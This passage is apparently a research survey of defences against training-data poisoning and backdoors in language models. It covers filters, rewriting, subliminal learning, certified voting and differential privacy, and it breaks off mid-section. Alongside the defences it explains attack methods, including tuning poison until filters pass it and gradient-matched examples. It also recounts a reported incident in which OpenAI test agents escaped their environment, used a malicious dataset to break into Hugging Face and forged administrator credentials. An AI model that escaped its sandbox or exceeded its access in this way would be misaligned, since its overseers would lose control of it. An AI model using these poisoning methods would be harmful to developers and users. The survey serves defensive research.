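In Plan C, it is easier for an attacker to train a disloyal model separately and put it in place of the one that passed the audit than to poison the training data. The author suspects that leading AI companies were in this situation in January 2026, though the note offers no evidence about any particular company.

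In Plan B, the attacker has to corrupt the model before the audit, but can do so with data that nobody will inspect. The auditors have to find the hidden behaviour by examining only the model, and the behaviour may appear only after a password. The author expects this approach to be inadequate in the long run.

With Plan A's record, the company can filter the data before training and consult it during the audit. The author thinks this gives defenders a strong advantage, but describes two ways an attacker might still win. The attacker could test poisoned data repeatedly against the company's filter until it passes, though the company could make this harder by restricting who knows how the filter works. The attacker could also get access to the model partway through training and use it to design examples that look innocent but push the weights in the direction the attacker wants. Such examples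 could appear in a complete and accurate log without arousing suspicion. The author suggests extra caution with any data generated during training.

The author thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A in place by the time the danger is serious, because very capable AI could help build the logging system. This is the most optimistic step in the argument, because the same AI systems might be what the company needs protection from. The note lists a misaligned AI among the possible attackers. The author would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A, partly because companies are most likely to be stuck with Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

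### What official texts ask for

Of the official texts, NSA's guidance is the most specific on integrity. Besides the signed logs, NSA asks maintainers to publish a hash for every item and to revisit the addresses periodically to check for changes. It says users should discard anything that fails the hash check and consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. It also says organisations that lack the resources to vet a web crawl should not use one until better safeguards exist. The guidance is much vaguer on filtering out poisoned data, which NSA calls a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

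NSA's May 2025 advice suggests that, if there are few poisoned examples, adding clean data to outnumber them can make the model "forget" them. This suggestion looks weaker now, because the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, published later that year, found that extra clean data had little effect on a simple backdoor.

The NIST taxonomy also recommends that publishers provide hashes and that users verify their downloads. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't name a method, so a developer could comply with hashes, filters, audits or some mixture. In 2025, China published recommended national standards on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and a separate one on data annotation, the stage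 at which a contractor could falsify labels.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had escaped their test environment and were looking for solutions to the tasks. Someone who breaks into such a site could alter data for many developers at once.

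There is no public evidence that this intrusion altered anyone's training data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still investigating at the time. It later reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was the task solutions, stored in five datasets, according to Shivam's summary in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*.

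These findings depend on which records the investigators could examine. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face found no database write from the machines it examined, but this doesn't show that the agents could not have written anything. They had found 14 exposed user credentials with write access to the site. OpenAI also says that agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset there, though none of these accounts describes a developer training on it.

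The agents got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run hidden commands while processing it. The dataset would have passed a hash check because it had not changed since the attacker uploaded it. The agents also stole a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to forge administrator credentials. That key was unrelated to datasets, but an attacker who stole a dataset signing key could use it to sign altered data.

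Anyone who recorded hashes of a Hugging Face dataset before July can download it again and check whether the hashes match. Without earlier hashes or an old copy, users have to rely on the company's investigation.

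## Filtering and rewriting data before training

Hashes and signed logs preserve whatever a developer approves, so the developer has to deal with poison before approving the data. The developer can filter it out, or have a language model rewrite every document in the hope that this removes the poison.

### Quality filters as an accidental defence

Developers already discard most pages with comments, though they do this to improve text quality rather than security. A filter's performance against poison can be described by its *recall*, the share of poisoned items it catches, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of clean items it wrongly removes.

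HALFLIFE, a stage-by-stage estimate by Graf and colleagues, puts the chance that a comment planted on a random page ends up in the corpus at about 0.13%. The filters remove 94.5% of the planted comments that reach them, but they also remove 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments. Whether a planted comment gets through seems to depend mostly on the rest of the page. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, the comments did not get through significantly more often.

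Quality filters don't check whether a text is true. One test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try roughly 820,000 pages, assuming those pages pass the filters at the usual rate. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could feasibly reach up to a million pages. But some sites may block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show, and the researchers tested only one developer's filters.

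Anyone can buy advertisements on other people's pages, but the way pages load them keeps their text out of the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because ad networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the code, most slots filled, but about three quarters held the advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers keep apart from the page's own text. Ad networks use these frames to isolate advertisements from the host page, which also keeps the advertisements out of training data.

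A developer could prevent poisoning through comments by removing them during text extraction, but this would lose whatever is useful in them. Graf and colleagues also suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or comparing successive crawls of a page and flagging new text from users.

### How much a dedicated filter has to catch

Suppose a developer adds a filter designed to find poison, and N poisoned documents reach it. With recall r, N × (1 − r) of them get through. If an attack needs T documents, the filter stops it only if

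r > 1 − T/N

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, and 100 were too few. The table shows the recall a filter needs to bring the number of poisoned documents below each of these numbers. The last column estimates how many comments an attacker would have to post, on pages that accept them, for that many to get past ordinary quality filters.

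| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall to leave fewer than 250 | Recall to leave fewer than 100 | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | above 90% | above 96% | 63,000 |
| 25,000 | above 99% | above 99.6% | 630,000 |
| 250,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.96% | 6.3 million |

An imperfect filter is still useful because it makes the attacker plant more text. If recall rises from 90% to 99%, the attacker has to post 630,000 comments instead of 63,000, which site moderators are more likely to notice. This helps less against an insider, who can add more documents directly with almost no extra effort.

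A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would discard ten million clean documents from a corpus of a billion. If it caught 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents in that corpus, only about one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned. One person spending a minute on each flagged document would need more than 80 years of full-time work to check them all, so in practice the filter has to delete documents without human review.

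A filter that looks for unusual text may remove only 1% of a corpus but much more of the material in a small language or a specialised field. This could do more harm than losing a random 1% of the corpus, which would probably do little.

### Perplexity, duplicates and model judges

A perplexity filter runs a trusted language model over each document and removes those that are too hard for the model to predict. It should catch poison made of random tokens, like the gibberish documents in the 250-document experiments. It may also remove parts lists, code and text in languages that the model handles badly. It is unlikely to catch poison written as ordinary prose.

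A duplicate filter removes documents that repeat one another. It can catch a page that an attacker posts many times, but it can miss a comment repeated across different pages, because the comment is only a small part of each page. Graf and colleagues included a check for duplicate documents, but it did not change how many planted comments survived. Comparing shorter passages would catch exact repeats, but an attacker can have a language model word the message differently each time.

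A language model can also judge whether each example is fit for training. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can recognise a harmful answer that is well written. But because it judges each example separately, it can miss poisoned examples that cause harm only through their combined effect on the model.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors on poison of this kind. They considered a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users. The attacker contributes an ordinary maths question with its answer, plus an exchange in which the prompt asks for a question on that topic and the reply is the same question. The model learns from such exchanges to answer requests for questions by reciting its training data, including questions that other people contributed. In one model, the attacker could recover 2.4% of other people's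 questions almost word for word without poisoning, and 8.4% after adding 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 genuine ones. Unlike a typical backdoor, this attack aims to leak data, but a filter still has to find the planted examples.

Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the prompts alone, the replies alone and both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of texts. The researchers also had a language model judge each full exchange on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. The table gives the recall for all ten configurations.

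| Detector | Prompts | Replies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% |

Five of the ten caught none of the poison. DATE caught 40%, but that may be just two of five distinct prompts, because the researchers had removed duplicates beforehand. Only 2% of what DATE flagged was poisoned. CVDD on replies had the best overall result but still missed most of the poison. Of the examples the judge flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, about the same as in a random selection.

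The judge's failure is understandable, because asking for a maths question and getting one is a reasonable exchange. A developer who knew about this attack could delete all requests for questions, but developers usually have to filter data without knowing what an attacker is trying to do.

### Spectral signatures

Instead of examining the text or image itself, a developer can examine what a model makes of it. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before producing an answer. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network trained on poisoned data would give the trigger a prominent place in these numbers, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. Their method looks for the trace this leaves:

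1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record each one's representation, R(x).
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̄, from each.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average along that direction.
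6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned examples that the developer thinks the label could contain.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new model from scratch on what is left.

Suppose a label has ten images, and each representation is just two numbers. Eight clean images are spread evenly around (0, 0), all within a distance of 1, and two poisoned images are at (6, 0). The average is (1.2, 0), and the points vary most along the horizontal axis. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that axis. The poisoned images are 4.8 away, so each scores about 23. The clean images are at most 2.2 away, so each scores at most 4.84. If the developer allows for two poisoned images, the method removes the three highest-scoring images, which are the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

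Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one attack, they added 250 pictures of planes with a small mark, labelled as birds. The trained model classified 74.2% of 1,000 marked test images as birds. The method removed all but 57 of the poisoned images, and after retraining the rate fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without the poisoned images. With 500 poisoned images, the attack was stronger, but the method left only seven of them. In most of the other attacks, it left few or none. It did not work on the raw pixels, where the mark had too little effect on the overall variation.

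The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let ε be the share of examples that are poisoned, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within the clean and poisoned groups in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate almost all of the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least

σ × √(6/ε)

If poison makes up 10% of the data, the guarantee requires a distance of about 8σ. For 250 documents among the roughly 155 million that a 13-billion-parameter model trains on, it requires about 1,900σ. The method can work at shorter distances, but rare poison is hard to find this way because a few documents add so little to the overall variation that the main direction will probably reflect something ordinary, such as the difference between English and French.

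Using spectral signatures to filter pretraining data also poses practical problems. Pretraining text has no labels to divide it into groups. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process computer code, but still works label by label. Training once to find the poison and again without it would also double the cost of pretraining, the most expensive stage.

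### Looking for what poisoned examples have in common

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training run. It filters datasets of paired images and text, based on the idea that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. The examples must therefore share something, such as a phrase or a false pairing of image and caption.

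TraceGuard uses existing public models to convert each image and text into a list of numbers, then finds every example's ten nearest neighbours. If a picture of a dog has a caption about a cat, similar pictures will have captions about dogs, and the mismatch counts against the example. TraceGuard also measures how often phrases recur across the collection, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It combines six such measurements into five rankings of how suspicious the examples are, and looks for examples near the top of several. To decide how many to remove, it looks for the point where the rankings stop agreeing, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many examples are poisoned.

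Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best competing filter. When training used the filtered data, 13 of the attacks scored 1% or less on their respective success metrics.

Detecting most of the poison did not always stop an attack, because the missed examples could be enough to sustain it. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

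Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. When an attack that relied on a repeated phrase alternated between two wordings instead, recall fell to 12.7% and the attack's success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Changing both the images and the wording of another attack, BadCLIP++, cut recall to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%.

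The results at low poisoning rates matter most for pretraining, because 250 documents are far less than 5% of a large corpus. TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poison at all four rates tested below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean collection drawn from several sources, so a developer can't treat a flag from TraceGuard as evidence of an attack.

### Rewriting the data

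A language model can rewrite every document before training, so the developer doesn't need to know which ones are poisoned. If a trigger is a strange string of characters, the rewriting model will probably drop it.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used a model to rewrite fine-tuning data. For each training example, their method gives the model instructions to make the text safe, along with similar examples retrieved from a collection known to be harmless. They tested the method on four open models and five backdoor attacks, measuring how often prompts containing a trigger drew a harmful response.

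Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 74.6%. Rewriting with safety instructions alone reduced it to 40.2%, and adding the harmless examples reduced it to 30.7%. The best defence that didn't use rewriting, which screens output as the model writes it, left the rate at 49.0%. The paper's headline improvement of 25.7% over other kinds of rewriting is a relative reduction, and adding the harmless examples lowered the rate by 9.5 percentage points. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much. Even with both the instructions and the examples, nearly a third of triggered prompts still worked, and the attacks came from an existing benchmark, so nobody had adapted them to survive rewriting.

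The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting with harmless examples limited that share to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing had no effect. Rewriting did not lower the models' average scores on standard benchmarks, and in one timing test it lengthened the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting a pretraining corpus would take far more compute, since the rewriting model would have to generate roughly as much text as the corpus contains.

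Some developers already rewrite web pages to improve their quality, so Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes planted text. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and verbatim repetition in 1.0%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% and the harmful content in 70.0%.

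These results are compatible with Halloran and Bhatt's, because the two rewriting models had different instructions. A faithful paraphrase should keep a text's meaning, including any false claims. A model told to make a text safe may remove a harmful answer, but it will probably keep praise for a car maker. Rewriting is therefore most promising against backdoors with strange triggers and least promising against propaganda. If rewriting removes a trigger but keeps the harmful answer, the trained model may learn to give that answer to ordinary prompts, where the developer is more likely to notice it.

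### When the target behaviour is absent from the data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned data need not contain any version of the behaviour the attacker wants, so filters for harmful content can miss it. The method is meant as a defence that lets a dataset's owner tell whether somebody has trained a model on the dataset. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and publishes neither.

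Training on any text changes the weights in a particular direction, given by the gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the gradient that the secret would produce, then searched for different texts whose gradients point the same way. The search maximises

cos(g_secret, g_poison)

where g_secret and g_poison are the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A model that trains on enough of these texts is pushed towards the secret without ever seeing it.

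The researchers scattered such texts through the pretraining data of models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The owner could detect the secret even when the texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, with a false-alarm probability below one in 10^55. Benchmark scores did not drop. The test was easier to pass than a test for a working backdoor, because a token of the secret response counted if it was among the model's most likely predictions (up to the top 20), even if the model would not have written it. The method also requires knowing the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens.

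A developer who discovered the secret prompt could search a perfectly preserved corpus for it and find nothing. But a perplexity filter might catch the poisoned texts, because the method used to find them optimizes only the direction of their gradients, not their readability. A duplicate filter could also catch them, because the researchers repeated the texts to reach the intended share of the corpus.

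### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait by training on text written by another model that has the trait, even though the text has no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. A judge filtering the training data would find nothing about cats to remove from a sequence such as "845, 778, 982".

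Rewriting could pass on the rewriting model's own traits, since that model chooses every word of the new corpus. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference by training on the teacher's paraphrases, even when they are faithful to the original texts. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. A rewriting model with a harmful trait might therefore pass it on while removing poison from the data. So far, the evidence for this is limited to cases where teacher and student are the same model, and results across different models are mixed.

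Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of extra weights. If that is right, the danger is mainly to LoRA fine-tuning, not to pretraining. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers can't easily tell whether those results depend on LoRA.

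Since reading the data doesn't help, *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace the behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, usually by comparing gradients. The researchers tested three attribution methods on three open models, with three animals for each model. They ranked the number sequences by estimated contribution, trained new students on different parts of the ranking and asked each student for its favourite animal 200 times.

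The best method, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. When one model was tested for a preference for dogs, the 30% of sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest had the same effect as the whole dataset, and removing them largely eliminated the preference. The method worked much less well on the same model for elephants. On the largest model, ranking whole sequences was almost useless for most animals. Ranking individual tokens was more reliable, because the signal seems to be in a small share of tokens scattered across many sequences.

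Weckbecker and colleagues compared these methods with a simpler one, which excludes from training the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. The simpler method usually worked better, but it requires access to those other teachers. Attribution requires a model that has already learned the trait and a developer who knows which trait to look for. Neither approach can screen new data for an unknown trait before anyone has trained a model on it.

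A developer may have more success examining the model that generated the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording where generated text came from and testing the source model for unwanted traits. This approach works only if the records are accurate and the trait shows up in the tests.

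## Training methods with a proven limit on what poison can do

An attacker who knows how a filter works can often disguise poison to get past it. Instead of relying on a filter, a developer can choose a training method that limits how much a few examples can change the model, whatever they contain. A *certified defence* is a training method with a proof that no poisoning below a stated size can change a given prediction. That size is called the prediction's certificate.

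Most defences have no proven limit on the harm poison can do and have only withstood the attacks researchers have tried so far. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeating cycle in which each new defence is quickly broken by stronger attacks adapted to it. A certificate, which is a proof of such a limit, holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet, but only up to a stated amount of poison.

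### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a certified defence for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list. It has four steps:

1. Choose a number of groups, k.
2. Assign each training example to a group by a fixed rule. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the group number.
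3. Train one model on each group.
4. To classify a new input, ask every model for a label and return the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label that comes first in the list wins.

The rule in step 2 must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to the groups in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and push every later example into a different group, which would change all k models. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each group's examples and fix the random seed.

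An inserted example lands in exactly one group, so it affects one model and can change at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two, so the certificate is half the gap, rounded down:

certificate = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not.

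Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. Inserting 200 examples could flip 200 votes and produce a 500 to 500 tie, so the certificate is 200 if the original winner wins ties and 199 if the runner-up does. In language models, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Resisting that many insertions requires a gap of about 500 votes, such as 750 to 250. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the certificate is at most 500.

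Inserting or deleting an example counts as one change, but altering one counts as two because the altered version may belong to a different group. A vote of 700 to 300 therefore certifies the prediction against about 200 insertions but only about 100 alterations.

The developer can calculate a certificate without clean data. If the vote on the actual dataset has a certificate of 200, removing up to 200 poisoned examples would not change the prediction, though the prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, assuming that the trigger would not work on models trained without poison. The developer can calculate the certificate for each input as it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger.

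### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), small photographs (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, about 39,000). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. The last column shows the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

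| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

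Using more models allows larger certificates, but each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. On the photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and the median certificate.

Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, and the developer divides only the labels among the groups. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0% of images correctly and certified half of them against 392 false labels.

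Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get a stronger guarantee from the same vote by training d times as many models and using each example in d of them. A poisoned example still reaches the same share of the models, but some of those may already vote for the attacker's label, so poisoning them doesn't help the attacker. Accounting for this raised certified accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB. These gains required a d of 32, and training takes d times as much compute.

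Rezaei and colleagues add a second round of voting between the two leading labels. Models that voted for another label now vote for whichever of the two they scored higher, which tends to widen the gap. The gain was up to 4.7 points on MNIST and about 3 on the other two datasets, with no extra training.

The abstract also reports gains of 12 to 27 points over the previous best method. The largest gain was in one CIFAR-10 setting, where certified accuracy against 20 changes rose from 19.9% to 47.6%. Most of this gain came from training 32 models on each group and averaging their scores, since adding the second round to this averaging gained at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. With 16 models per group, the combined gain was only 7.6 points.

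*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that voting schemes have limited room for improvement. If the conjecture is true, Levine and Feizi's method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as much as possible from its examples. Much larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

### Limiting the influence of each example

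*Differential privacy* is a second way to get a guarantee. It ensures that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the result. Researchers developed it to protect people's privacy, but *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) shows that it also limits poisoning.

Differentially private training is random, so any behaviour has some probability of appearing in the trained model. Let p be that probability with clean data and p′ the probability after one example changes. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every behaviour and every such change,

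p′ ≤ e^ε × p + δ

A smaller ε or δ gives a stronger guarantee. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that it clips gradients to limit how much any one example can change the weights, and adds random noise.

If an attacker changes k examples, the developer can apply the inequality k times. Leaving δ aside, this gives

p′ ≤ e^(kε) × p

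The bound weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples, k, grows. If ε = 2 and a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing after clean training, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most about seven in a million. With six, the limit is about 16%, and with seven it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Ma and colleagues state the same result in terms of how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. To divide the expected distance by τ, the attacker has to change at least ln(τ)/ε examples. To guarantee that changing 250 examples can't cut that distance to a tenth, ε would have to be about 0.009.

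VaultGemma, a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, shows how far current practice is from a useful proven limit on poisoning. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), says that Google pretrained the whole model with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. The report makes no claim about poisoning, but at these values the δ terms alone add up to more than 100% with 13 poisoned sequences. The bound then rules nothing out, even for a behaviour that would never appear by chance. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens fills more than one sequence, and the report counts repeated copies separately.

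Providing even this guarantee made the model much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Some of the difference may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. The VaultGemma team says the model is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

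*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of the models' writing. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, which was closer to Gemma 3's 51.9% and well ahead of GPT-2's 27.7%.

Differential privacy may protect better in practice than the bound implies. Ma and colleagues attacked private learners and did less damage than the theory allows, though their attacks worked when they could poison enough examples. This extra protection is unproven, so a developer who relies on it knows only that it has held up against the attacks tried so far.

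### Splitting a pretraining corpus

Voting has a different problem with pretraining, which is that each model gets too little data. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 1,000 groups, with one model trained on each, leaves 260 million tokens per model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, and the smallest model in the 250-document experiments was about 46 times larger. Using fewer groups helps only a little, because certifying that 250 insertions can't change the result takes at least 500 groups, even if the vote is unanimous.

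Training so many tiny models would take little compute, but they would know very little, and voting can't supply facts that most of them never learned. If a true but obscure fact appears in 100 documents, at most 100 of the 1,000 models are trained on it, so it may well lose the vote. A method that stops 100 documents from changing an answer therefore also makes it hard for the system to learn an answer from 100 accurate documents. Differential privacy involves the same trade-off, which may partly explain VaultGemma's low score on general knowledge.

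The certificate probably greatly underestimates how many poisoned documents a real attack would need, because it assumes that one is enough to control a model. If controlling each small model took 250 documents, an attacker who had to change 250 votes would have to plant 62,500, even with perfect control over which group each document entered. This figure is an extrapolation, because the 250-document experiments included no models this small.

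### Certificates for generated text

Even with enough data for every group, voting on labels doesn't extend directly to free text. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine stay the same. Models can also word the same answer differently, which splits their votes.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. *Stability* means poisoning can't change any token of the output. *Validity* means poisoning can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, though it may change the wording in other ways.

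For example, suppose 100 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. "I" gets 45 votes, "Sorry" gets 40, "Sure" gets none, and the other 15 are scattered. Three changed votes could make "Sorry" win, so stability holds against only two changes. But to make "Sure" win, the attacker must move 29 votes to it from the two leading words, so validity holds against 28 changes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, does this calculation for any number of competing words.

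Ghitu and Wicker tested the defence on an agent that chooses an outside tool for each request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on each group. For the median test request, the choice of tool was certified against 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the dataset. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so how much the defence reduces accuracy is unknown.

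Answering a request took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running all 500 models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answering about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Guarantees were much weaker for open-ended replies than for choosing a tool from a list, which is close to classification. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of preference pairs into 20 groups and trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A plain vote certified the stability of about the first six tokens of a reply against one change to the data, and of half a token or less on average against nine changes. Guarantees of validity covered more tokens, 20 to 25 against one change and 8 or 9 against nine. With 20 groups, no simple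 vote can certify against more than ten changes.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried an actual backdoor attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference pairs, far more than any of these certificates covers. The attack was meant to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger phrase. They measured success by how much more often the subject appeared than with a model trained on clean data. In the worst case, voting reduced this increase from 48.9 percentage points to 5.7. But each voting model had only a twentieth as many training steps as the single model it was compared with, so it may also have learned less of what the developer wanted, which the reported scores don't measure.

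All these models start from the same pretrained weights, and the certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, every group's model would start from the affected weights, and a backdoor in them could make all the models vote for the attacker's chosen output.

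## Whether later training removes a backdoor, and how one can be found

If poisoned data gets past the filters and affects the pretrained model, the developer can still try to undo its effects in post-training. Fine-tuning on good answers might overwrite what the model learned from the poisoned data, even if nobody knows the data was there. It is hard to tell whether this has worked.

### Gone, weaker or untriggered

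Suppose a developer trains a poisoned model on clean data, tests it and sees nothing wrong. The training may have removed the backdoor, or only weakened it so that the trigger works less often. Or the backdoor may be as strong as before, and the tests missed it because the prompts didn't contain the trigger.

Someone who knows the trigger can put it in the test prompts, but telling a weak backdoor from none still takes many attempts. If the trigger works in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing nothing in n attempts is

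(1 − p)^n

In one model that Hu and colleagues trained on 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked in about 0.07% of attempts. At that rate, a tester would need about 4,300 prompts containing the trigger for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

### What safety training did to planted backdoors

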